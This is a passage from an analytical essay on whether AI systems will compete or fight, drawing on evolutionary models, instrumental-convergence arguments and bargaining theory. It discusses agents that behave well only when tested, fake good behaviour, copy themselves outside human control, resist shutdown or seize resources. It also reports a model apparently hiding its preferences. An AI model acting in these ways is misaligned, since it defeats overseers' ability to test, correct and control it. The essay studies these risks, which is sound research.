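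The screening seems to work at first, as the corner-cutters' share falls from 10% to 7.4% over five periods. By then, however, more than half of them are agents that pass the tests, and the number of these agents grows by 14% each period. After 12 periods there are more corner-cutters than at the start, and about nine in ten of them behave well when tested. Yet operators now catch only about one per period, compared with three in the first, so anyone judging progress by the number caught would think the problem was nearly solved.

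Harsher penalties may not help. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents that give up a share c of their copies by behaving well. People penalise any agent they judge to be selfish by cutting its copies by a share π. If people never make mistakes, good behaviour wins when π is greater than c. The threshold of one in six is the case where c is one-sixth, because rule-keepers leave one-sixth fewer copies than corner-cutters.

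Lo and Zhao then suppose that people misjudge 10% of agents. They also add two kinds of selfish agent: those that fake good behaviour and those that copy themselves outside human control. In their example, behaving well reduces the number of copies an agent makes by 10%, faking good behaviour reduces it by 15% and escaping reduces it by 20%. Well-behaved agents do best only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. When the penalty is 90%, the fakers do best, because people sometimes punish well-behaved agents by mistake and the punishment is severe. Better detection does more good than harsher punishment in the same model, because halving the error rate to 5% would remove the upper limit and any penalty above about 11% would favour good behaviour.

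Checking how AI systems behave also takes effort, and if everyone benefits equally from well-behaved AI, people who leave the checking to others get the same benefit without the effort. In Lo and Zhao's model, people who don't check then gradually replace those who do, and the pressure on AI systems to behave well disappears.

### Systems with nothing of their own to protect

Detection would matter less if AI systems had no tendency to look after themselves. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, argues that they have none by default. Evolution selects whole organisms, so every ability an animal has exists because it, or something linked to it, helped the animal's ancestors survive and reproduce. AI developers select parameters, architectures, training procedures and data according to how well the resulting system performs its tasks, not whether a particular system survives.

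Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, also doubts that AI systems will be lasting individuals that could compete. A single AI product may use dozens of models, each only for a brief task. Copies of a system can also pool what they learn, so the knowledge can persist even if no single copy does. Two such products could still compete for customers, but only their owners would stand to gain.

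Drexler still sees risks in AI. Language models learn from text by people who value survival and pursue power, and they can reproduce those patterns when the context prompts them. Self-preserving behaviour could also result from reinforcement learning, from designs that maintain goals over time, or from economic pressure. He calls this "contingent agency" because it depends on conditions that people could change. He worries most that AI systems will become too good at pleasing people, as social media feeds have done by optimising for engagement. In January 2026 he revised the essay, renamed it *The Resource Frame*, and added an explicit statement that AI systems can and do show goal-directed behaviour.

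The revised essay also argues that Drexler's opponents must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerously autonomous, while he needs to show only that some designs remain steerable. He is right if the claim is that capable agents compete by their nature. But a steerable design can still lose customers to a less scrupulous one, so his argument doesn't refute a claim about populations of AIs. Hendrycks's case centres on economic pressure, which Drexler mentions in a footnote as one source of contingent agency.

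Some writers also doubt that developers can separate ability from wanting. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, uses "wanting" to describe behaviour rather than feelings. It argues that a system that can finish a long and difficult task has to keep working towards the result when it meets obstacles. If so, customers who pay for agents that can work alone for weeks are also paying for agents that act as if they want things. But an agent can persist at a task without trying to keep itself running after the task is done.

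### The exchange over evolvable AI

In July 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) published a reply by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry to a letter from Boudry. Boudry agreed with them that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but thought they had overstated how close it was. He later answered their reply in his newsletter.

Boudry answered their earlier objection that AI developers, unlike farmers, select for intelligence by arguing that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The example shows that ability in one domain needn't bring a desire to dominate. But an AI agent with access to software and money has more ways to evade its operators than a chess program, which can only choose moves.

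In their reply, Müller and colleagues argued that even careful breeders could fail, because they would have to judge complex AI systems by outward behaviour alone. Tests of behaviour can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry responded that dog breeders had the same limitation until recently, since they chose dogs for their looks and behaviour without knowing anything about the genes involved.

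The comparison with dog breeding shows that breeding can work without such knowledge, but a rare flaw can do far more harm in a widely used AI agent than in a dog. Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks would miss this about 90% of the time. If people then used copies of the agent for a million tasks a day, they could expect about 100 disasters daily.

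Boudry did not contest that AI systems had already copied themselves in tests, and he endorsed a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

The two sides differ more over how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues cited the precautionary principle and argued that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, policy should address the worst that experts consider possible. Boudry objected that this ignores the harm of going without a technology. He said the ban on Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop meant to prevent vitamin A deficiency, led to tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. But he accepted that a narrower principle might apply to risks that are both catastrophic and irreversible. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents could satisfy both sides, because it would prevent few of the benefits people expect from AI.

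### Whether deception presupposes selfishness

Müller and colleagues also warned that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help them gain further abilities, including replication. An agent that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness to avoid being discarded. Boudry and Friederich reply that this threatens to make the argument circular. The agent has a motive to hide its selfishness only if it is already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from.

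Boudry later added that biologists use "deception" for false signals that benefit the deceiver's survival or reproduction. A moth with deceptive markings doesn't know what it is doing, but its genes spread because the markings fool predators. He sees no equivalent benefit for a language model, since its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. He thinks a model that produces deceptive text is mostly continuing a story in line with its training on human writing.

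The charge of circularity holds against the claim that selection makes AI systems selfish because they scheme to evade selection. But hidden corner-cutting can spread without any scheming. In the example of 100 agents, two corner-cutters happened to behave well in tests, perhaps because the tests differed from real work in ways that affected their behaviour. They had no interest in surviving and no idea that anyone was selecting them. They became common because operators removed the others.

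Deception may also affect whether an AI system spreads. If customers keep agents that conceal their mistakes and drop agents that admit them, developers will have a reason to copy the design that conceals. Boudry argues that deception is currently a disadvantage because AI companies retrain their models when they find it, but this puts no pressure on the deception they miss. He and Friederich also say that a truly Darwinian process would need deception to persist over many generations without developers responding effectively, and they knew of no compelling reason to expect that. Whether deception does persist will depend on how much of it developers can detect.

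### When domestication fails or ends

Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. If an army selects AI systems for their ability to kill, it controls their reproduction and gets the systems it wanted. Boudry and Friederich compare such systems to the American Bully XL, a type of dog bred for aggression and sometimes dangerous to its owners. Breeders can keep rivalry out of AI systems only if they want to, but two hostile armies would each want systems that could defeat the other's.

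Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations, selection would favour those that resisted being switched off. Boudry finds it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral in this way, by accident or because someone releases it deliberately. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in October that small models might be only months away from being able to copy themselves.

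Even then, Boudry expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe, with people using domesticated AI systems to hunt down feral ones. Hackers and security companies have fought over computer viruses for decades without either side winning permanently, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But computer viruses are weak evidence for his prediction because most don't mutate, which is why he and Friederich treat them as a marginal case of natural selection.

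Feral AI might be poorly equipped to survive on its own because its ancestors were domesticated. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how animals and plants become feral, explains that domestication can make an organism less able to thrive in the wild. But it notes that some domesticated species have returned to the wild successfully, sometimes to people's great frustration.

Good behaviour that breeders had instilled might not last. Lo and Zhao give an example in which helping people leaves an agent with 5% fewer copies, and AI systems go through 50 generations for every human one. If people then stopped controlling which systems spread, and gave helpful and selfish systems the same support, the ratio of helpful to selfish agents would fall to about 8% of its starting value within one human generation.

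Feral AI systems might also be intelligent enough to direct their own evolution. Boudry and Friederich see no reason to expect this self-directed evolution to produce selfishness the way blind selection does. But people would no longer be the breeders, so the human preference for docility would affect the outcome only if the AI systems shared it.

Boudry and Friederich deliberately set aside the argument that AI systems will seek resources because resources help with almost any goal. Breeding AI systems for obedience would not necessarily prevent them from seeking resources, since even an obedient system may need more computing power to do what its owner asks.

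## The case that scarce resources make rivals of AI systems with different goals

Boudry and Friederich set aside an argument that doesn't depend on evolution. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to seek resources to help them achieve their goals. Bostrom developed the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Philosophers call it instrumental convergence because agents with different final goals (the things they seek for their own sake) converge on the same means.

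Omohundro's usual example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. Omohundro (2013) points out in *Rational agents have universal drives* that the robot could win more games with more computing power, or with money to hire chess tutors. Nothing in its goal counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them. It would also benefit from moving early, since whoever reaches a resource first can keep others from using it. If someone else already had the resource, the robot might trade for it, steal it or kill for it.

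Agents with different final goals can each achieve more with more resources. Because resources are finite, each agent has a reason to take what the others want. That reason can be outweighed, however, and even Omohundro's original argument treats competition as a default that people could override. He describes the drives behind it as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and he recommends building AI systems with cooperative goals and enforcing laws against the rest, much as societies restrain human sociopaths.

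### Whether resources help with almost any goal

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tests the first step mathematically. He supposes we know nothing about an agent's final goals, only that it picks the option with the highest expected value by its own standards. If one option leaves open everything another does and more, the agent can't do worse by choosing it. Staying in operation roughly fits this description. So does acquiring money or computing power, but only if you ignore what the agent gives up to get them.

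Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out one of them and leave the other nine equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An easily pleased agent that objects to only one outcome should rule it out, because the alternative leaves a 1 in 12 chance of it. A hard-to-please agent that cares about only one outcome should make it more likely, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance instead of 1 in 9. Tarsney uses a case like this to prove that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose.

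He concludes that instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would tempt almost any of them. It may not be very informative about agents in a complex multipolar world, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things they might value. This is a problem for the claim that AI systems will compete, since competition involves several parties.

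One agent's power does not always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping another suggests. Each friend then has complete control over the order. Power comes at least partly at others' expense when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, which is the situation the resource argument describes.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model how an agent uses resources when it cares what happens in some regions of the universe but not in others. In a region it doesn't care about, the agent may find a project that eventually replaces whatever resources it uses, as solar panels generate the energy that went into making them. The agent loses nothing from such a project, and it gains if the resources produced are useful elsewhere. It will therefore tend to exploit the region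 unless its goals give it a specific reason not to. It will trade with others only while trade brings in more resources than force would.

However, the model has only one decision-maker. Exploiting the regions can take substantial resources, but nobody in them plans a defence, forms an alliance or retaliates. The model therefore describes a powerful agent among weak neighbours better than several agents of similar strength.

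### From useful to worth taking

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that resources are useful but denies that agents will therefore pursue them by any means. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. In his view, the leading arguments don't establish the third.

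One of those arguments is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. It concerns an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. If you shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles favour keeping options open as favour closing them. A system that has shut down can only stay shut down, so most shuffles favour avoiding shutdown.

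Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the off switch with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the environment, so by the same theorem most agents would go in and stay there. If a clever agent would instead notice that Dreamland's states are all much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict what it will do. Thorstad also objects that the shuffles don't account for training. A decently raised person is unlikely to harm an old lady crossing the street, even though there are many ways to harm her and few ways to help her.

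His objections are stronger against the prediction that humans will lose control than against the one that AI systems will compete. He hopes to be paid every month, and people who want salaries compete for jobs, even though they don't rob anyone. The second of his three claims is enough to produce that kind of rivalry.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives a further reason for doubt. Gallow finds that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, and attacking a strong rival usually leaves a great deal to chance. As Thorstad notes, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. Destroying another AI system could reduce them in the same way.

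### How much an agent would risk for more

Suppose an agent holds half of all resources and can gamble for the rest. It gets everything if it wins but keeps only 1% if it loses. Whether it should accept depends on how much it values the second half compared with the first.

If value is proportional to resources, the agent should accept the gamble whenever its chance of losing, p, is below about 50%, because then (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0.01 > 0.5. A paperclip company that could always turn twice the steel into twice the paperclips might reason this way.

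If value is logarithmic, each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value, so going from 1% to 2% is worth as much as going from 50% to 100%. Suppose an agent with 50% of all resources can gamble on getting everything, but will be left with 1% if it loses. If p is the chance of losing, the agent accepts only if p × ln(0.01) > ln(0.5), which means p must be below about 15%. An agent with a bounded task may refuse at any odds. If its task needs a tenth of all resources, it already has enough, and the gamble can only hurt it.

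The result also depends on how much the agent has to lose. Suppose that it starts with 5% instead of half.

| How value depends on resources | Highest acceptable chance of losing, starting with 50% | Highest acceptable chance of losing, starting with 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | about 50% | about 96% |
| Logarithmic | about 15% | about 65% |
| All or nothing, with a tenth needed | none | anything short of certainty |

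Modest goals prevent conflict only if agents can meet them. The agent with the bounded task is the most peaceful of the three when it has the tenth of all resources it needs. With less than that it achieves nothing, so it has nothing to lose and becomes the most reckless. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* makes a similar point using hunger as an analogy. Most people who can buy food don't steal it, but almost anyone might if that were the only way to eat.

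*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to value extra resources much less as they gain more. In its main example, an agent values having w dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01w), which never exceeds 1. The first few hundred dollars provide nearly all of the possible value. Such an agent would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, had already argued that AI systems unsure of winning a conflict with humanity would have less reason to start one.

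Preferences like these wouldn't restrain an agent that was almost certain to win. Making an agent even more averse to risk wouldn't always help either, because one that cared enough about certainty would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than earn $394 with a 51% chance of payment. Developers also can't safely test whether caution about small sums would carry over to a real opportunity to seize power. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests training on gambles below $1,000 and testing on gambles of up to $100,000, but the stakes in seizing power would be far higher.

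### Why a few insatiable agents might set the terms

An agent with many goals will always have a use for more resources if even one of those goals is insatiable. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares people's wish for oxygen with their wish to improve the world. People stop seeking oxygen when they have enough, but someone who also wants to improve the world can always use more resources. Even an AI system whose only goal was to paint a car red could use more resources to check the colour and guard the car against being repainted.

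This shows that an agent might always prefer more resources, but not that it would risk much to get them. The logarithmic agent also always wants more, yet when it has half of all resources, it refuses a gamble with a 20% chance of losing. The supplement is mainly about superintelligence, which might be able to take what it wanted from humans at little risk. If AI systems are similar in strength, a slight preference for more resources might never justify a fight between them.

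Satisfying an AI system's modest goals could even let its ambitious ones determine its behavior. Redwood Research imagines a system whose unwanted motives are 90% easy to satisfy, such as a wish for high scores, and 10% ambitious. If developers give it the scores, only the ambitious motives remain unsatisfied. But the system could still lose the scores if developers caught it misbehaving, so it would remain more cautious than a purely ambitious one.

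A single agent with open-ended goals could lead others to compete for resources too. Suppose ten agents share 100 units of computing power. Nine need only 8 units each, while the tenth always seeks more. The nine use 72 units, so the tenth can claim the remaining 28 without taking any from the others. It then has more than three times as much as any other agent and can use the surplus to acquire more. The nine don't need more for their own work, but each may now want some for defence. If all nine tried to match the tenth, the ten agents would need 280 units in total, but only 100 are available.

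One ambitious agent can therefore turn nine contented agents into rivals. Together the nine still have 72 units to the tenth agent's 28, so they could defend themselves if each trusted the others to help. People who controlled the supply could also refuse to sell the tenth agent its extra units. The danger is greatest if nobody acts until the tenth agent is stronger than all the others combined.

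### Whether abundance ends competition

Finite resources cause less conflict when the supply is growing fast. The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, estimates that the world's computing capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. A company that kept a steady 22% of that capacity would have ended the year with about as much as the whole world had at the start. Taking everyone else's capacity by force would have gained it nothing that year if the fighting had stopped the growth, although it would then have owned whatever growth came later.

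Epoch AI expects the pace to slow, and shortages have continued despite the growth. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) cites an estimate by the market researcher IDC that supply agreements and AI orders take about half of available memory-chip capacity. Phone and computer makers must compete for the rest. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency also sees delays in connecting data centers to the electricity grid. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support.

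These shortages show that demand can grow as fast as supply, but factories and power lines take years to build, and supply may eventually catch up. Even then, control over decisions would remain scarce. So would goods such as first place in a contest, as the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025).

Schwitzgebel also argues that growing populations would eventually make ordinary resources scarce again. Even if AI systems could use nearly all the energy in a region expanding at almost the speed of light, the region's volume would grow only with the cube of time. It would become eight times larger between years 1,000 and 2,000, while a population that doubled just once a century would become about a thousand times larger. Agents with no interest in reproducing would still have to compete with the growing number that reproduced.

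Schwitzgebel doesn't predict that this competition will be hostile, since evolution often rewards cooperation. His argument depends on at least one lineage that keeps copying itself, so it is weaker if people or AI systems can reliably limit copying. But a single insatiable agent could have much the same effect without reproducing, by using every new chip and power plant for its own goals.

### Whether AI systems have lasting goals

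This case assumes that AI systems have goals that last long enough to make accumulating resources worthwhile. Drexler doubts that they have such goals by default. Boudry argues in an essay for Human Progress that developers should give AI systems only conditional, time-limited goals, which apply while a system is running and remain subject to further instructions.

A Redwood Research author asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 about its preferences and offered to donate money to charity according to its choice. It reluctantly chose an option in one of two trials and refused to choose in the other. It denied having any "persistent want" for donations, praise or money. This denial is weak evidence that the model lacked lasting goals, because a summary of its reasoning suggested it thought admitting to such preferences would be unwelcome.

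The goals developers specify may also differ from what training produces. *Risk-Averse AIs* warns that training may reinforce acquiring resources, because AI systems need resources to complete many training tasks. A habit of acquiring them could then develop even if every task had a modest goal and a clear end.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks that current AI systems care mainly about achieving whatever goal people give them. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his example of an AI system that has to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Hinton thinks a moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide to live in a better world. Thorstad makes a similar point about language models. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would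 give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and explained why. But an AI system can understand what people want without caring much about it, and Hinton still fears that a much smarter system would take control because that would be the easiest way to get things done.

Rivalry over resources doesn't require lasting goals. The two purchasing agents that wanted the same chips for a weekend would be rivals even if neither cared about anything beyond that booking. They would then have no reason of their own to hoard chips for later jobs, though their owners might still tell them to.

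## The case that capable AI systems would make deals instead of fighting

Two AI systems that want the same chips are rivals, but they don't have to fight over them. A fight would use up some of what they want, so both could do better by agreeing on a split. If capable AI systems can usually reach and keep such agreements, conflict could be rare even if they all compete.

The argument comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when both sides know that fighting is costly. They could instead agree in advance on something close to the expected result and save the cost of the war. They have this option even if no world government can stop them from fighting and each side expects to gain more than it loses, so neither condition is enough to explain why they fight.

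### The range of possible deals

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, dispute 100 units of computing power. If they fight, A will win everything with probability 0.6, and each side will lose the equivalent of 10 units whoever wins. A's expected gain from fighting is therefore 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 units, and B's is 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Every split that gives A between 50 and 70 units is better for both than a fight.

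In general, if p is A's chance of winning and each side's losses from the fighting itself are measured as a fraction of what is at stake, both sides prefer a deal that gives A a share between p minus A's losses and p plus B's losses. This range is as wide as the two losses combined, so a more destructive fight leaves more room for a deal. If each side's losses were only 1 unit, the range would shrink to between 59 and 61, but it would still exist. This is true even if A and B share no goals and don't care about each other.

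Fearon assumes that neither side likes to gamble, which may not be true of an AI system with an all-or-nothing task. Suppose B needs 60 units and has no use for fewer. A won't accept a split that gives B that much, so B would rather take its 40% chance of winning a fight. But the two could draw lots for all 100 units. If B had a 45% chance in the draw, it would be more likely to complete its task than by fighting, and A could expect 55 units instead of the 50 it could expect from a fight. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families.

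### Private information

A and B may fail to reach a deal because each knows something the other doesn't. Suppose A has secretly found a flaw in B's defences and puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while B puts its own at 0.6. A will insist on at least 70 units and B on at least 50, but there are only 100. With these costs, no split can satisfy both if their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1.2.

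They could agree on the odds if they pooled what they knew. But each wants a larger share, so each has a reason to exaggerate its strength and doubt the other's claims. Some information also loses its value when shared. If A proves that it knows about the flaw, B can fix it. Fearon describes a similar problem before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at about even if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence, but Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and revealing the plan of attack could have ruined it.

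Even if A and B agree on the odds, A may not know how much a fight would cost B. Suppose this cost is equally likely to be 10 or 35 units, and A can make one take-it-or-leave-it demand. B will accept a demand for 70 in either case. If A demands 95, B will give in if its cost is 35 and fight if its cost is 10, and A will average 72.5. A therefore does better by demanding 95, despite the even chance of a fight. B could announce that its cost is low, but it would say this whether or not it was true, so A would learn nothing.

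AI systems may be better than governments at estimating the odds of winning a conflict. Fearon suspects that leaders disagree about military strength less because of secrets than because wars are too complicated for them to analyse well. Two very capable AI systems with the same facts might reach the same estimate, though they would still have reasons to keep secrets from each other.

### Commitment problems

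A commitment problem arises when both sides would gain from a deal but at least one can't bind itself to keep it. Suppose A and B are disputing computing power that is worth 100 today and another 300 in the future, and a fight now would decide who gets all of it. A's chance of winning is 0.6 today, but A is training a successor that will raise it to 0.9.

B can expect 0.4 × 400 − 10 = 150 from fighting now. If B waits, the most A can give it today is the full 100. Later, B could expect only 0.1 × 300 − 10 = 20 from a fight, so A would have no reason to leave it more than that. So B fights now, because it can be sure of at most 120 by waiting.

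| | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 230 | 150 |
| Wait, with B taking everything today and no binding promise | 280 | 120 |
| Wait, with B taking everything today and a binding promise of 60 later | 240 | 160 |

Both would be better off if A could commit to leaving B 60 of the 300 future units. But B knows that once A is stronger, A can keep 280 of them without a fight. B fights now to avoid having to accept that split later, even though there are no secrets for it to uncover and it doesn't expect A to attack.

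With these numbers, B fights whenever it expects A's future chance of winning to exceed 0.8. Fast progress in AI could make shifts of this size common. A might avoid the fight by giving away some of its coming advantage, for instance by sharing enough of its training methods to keep its future chance below 0.8. Similarly, Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains.

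A disputed resource can create a commitment problem if it makes its owner stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because Finnish leaders expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Computing power is similar, because an AI system that gains more of it may be able to demand more next time. But Fearon finds that such a resource leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer causes a sudden jump in strength. A and B can trade a few chips at a time, so they could often avoid fighting, unless a few more chips would let one of them train a decisively stronger system.

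An advantage to striking first can also make peace unstable. Suppose a surprise attack raises either side's chance of winning by 0.15. A could then expect 65 units from attacking by surprise and B could expect 45, so keeping both from attacking would take 110 units, more than the 100 they have to divide. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace, but each fears that the other will shoot him in the back. He doubts that states often face an advantage this large, and thinks that smaller ones mainly narrow the range of deals. If surprise raised each side's chance by only 0.05, A and B could still agree on any split that gave A between 55 and 65 units.

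### Stakes that cannot be divided

A and B can divide chips, but only one of them can have the final say over a decision, so there might be no compromise that both prefer to fighting. Fearon gives the example of a throne that only one prince can occupy, but he doubts that indivisible stakes explain many wars, because the rivals could take turns, draw lots, or have the winner pay the loser.

These solutions work only if the parties keep their word. If A loses a draw for control, it can still start a fight and expect the equivalent of 50 units, so it has a reason to reject the result. Powell (2006), another political scientist, argues that for reasons like this one, indivisible stakes are a commitment problem rather than a separate cause of war.

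None of these obstacles makes a fight certain. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war began is like explaining why a coin landed heads. The bargaining model therefore doesn't support the claim that AI systems will inevitably fight, or that they will always make deals. It does suggest that the outcome depends heavily on whether they can reveal private information and keep their promises.

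### Reading each other's code

People often make promises credible by signing contracts. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes a contract as a conditional commitment, because each party commits to honouring it if the other does. But courts enforce most contracts, and two powerful AI systems might have no court above them. They might instead be able to enforce a deal by reading each other's code.

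*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed how this could work in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A and B each decide once, at the same time, whether to share spare computing power. If both share, each gains 2. If neither does, each gains 0. If only one shares, it loses 1 and the other gains 3. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse and gain nothing.

Now suppose that A and B each submit a program that makes the decision after reading the other's program. Both submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, share; otherwise, refuse". The programs match, so both share. If A switches to any other program, B's program refuses and A gains at most 0. The same is true for B, so neither side can benefit from changing its program alone, and the pair is a program equilibrium.

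The same method could solve the commitment problem over future computing power. If A's program contained an unchangeable rule to leave B 60 future units, and B could read it, B would have no reason to fight now. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each party at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. This covers a wide range of deals, including very unequal ones.

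However, programs that require an exact match are fragile. Two programs with the same behaviour would refuse to cooperate if one contained an extra space. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) explore less fragile versions. In one approach, each program runs the other to see what it does, so programs that act alike are treated the same. But if each program simply runs the other, neither may ever finish.

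Another approach uses proofs. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit DupocBot by defecting while it cooperates.

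Each copy of DupocBot cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will, so it isn't obvious what two copies will do. The answer follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Under this theorem, a system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both copies cooperate. If S has a proof, both copies will find it and cooperate, which makes S true. The theorem's condition therefore holds, and the copies cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs.

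The same logic can lead to surprising failures. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will refuse. It sounds more generous than DupocBot, but two copies of it refuse to cooperate, because the circular argument now proves refusal instead of cooperation. Critch and colleagues conclude that even the outcomes of single games between such programs remain poorly understood.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) simulated populations of eight programs in which those with higher payoffs became more common. When the programs could read each other's code in full, every population ended in complete cooperation, although universal refusal to cooperate was also an equilibrium. This is a counterexample to the idea that selection must favour rivalry, but it depends on that full access.

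### Whether AI systems could verify each other

Reading the other party's code helps only if that code determines what the party will do. A could show B one program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but acts differently, then reading programs doesn't change the possible equilibria, so both sides in the prisoner's dilemma again refuse to cooperate.

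Testing the other system without reading its code has a similar weakness, because A can behave well on B's test cases and differently in the real exchange. People face the same problem with agents that cut corners.

Most modern AI systems are also opaque neural networks, so two of them could exchange complete copies and still be unable to prove much about each other. DupocBot is only a few lines long, yet Duclaux and colleagues needed about 159,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics to formalise the theory, and they still could not settle some match-ups between programs. AI agents wrote most of those lines in about two months, which suggests that such proofs are getting easier to produce, but proving how a neural network will behave is much harder.

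AI systems might be able to make deals without formal proofs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models to interpret an opponent's code approximately. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well this might work on 239 programs that people had written to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they scrambled nearly all the names in the code. Newer models would probably do better. But most of these programs were not written to fool a reader, and a single mistake could be disastrous in a deal over something irreversible.

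Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write programs to play against each other. They told some models to cooperate honestly and others to deceive when that was to their advantage. In simulated populations playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the honest type or the deceptive type could become stable, so access to code made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it.

A and B could also hand the disputed chips to a short program that both understood, so that neither had to read the other's neural network. The program could release the chips on agreed terms, whatever A or B wanted later. However, it could enforce only the parts of the deal that it controlled. A might follow the terms for the chips while preparing an attack that the program could not detect.

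### Races to commit first

Systems that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. In the original dispute over 100 units, suppose A irrevocably commits to fight unless it receives 69. Once B learns this, it can get 31 by giving in or expect 30 from a fight, so it gives in. B could have gained just as much by committing first, so each has a reason to commit before the other does.

Kokotajlo (2019) warns in *The Commitment Races problem* that this could lead AI systems to make commitments before thinking carefully. He compares it to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash. Similarly, if A commits to taking at least 69 units just as B commits to taking at least 49, they will fight even though both know that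 many splits would have been better.

Conflict can happen even if neither side is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. They use slightly different mathematical rules for a fair split, so a request that one considers reasonable looks like bullying to the other. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into all-out war.

One objection is that a very capable system would foresee this and avoid it. Kokotajlo replies that such a system would benefit from thinking longer but might lose its chance to influence others if it waited, so it could make its commitments while it was less wise than it would later be. People seldom carry out such threats, but they also find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system might only need to alter its code. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is serious, and he doesn't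 claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome.

A compulsory delay before commitments became binding would help. A and B could then discover that their demands added up to 118 units and withdraw them in time. But each might hold out, hoping the other would withdraw first, and they would need some way to enforce the delay.

### Merging goals and forming a singleton

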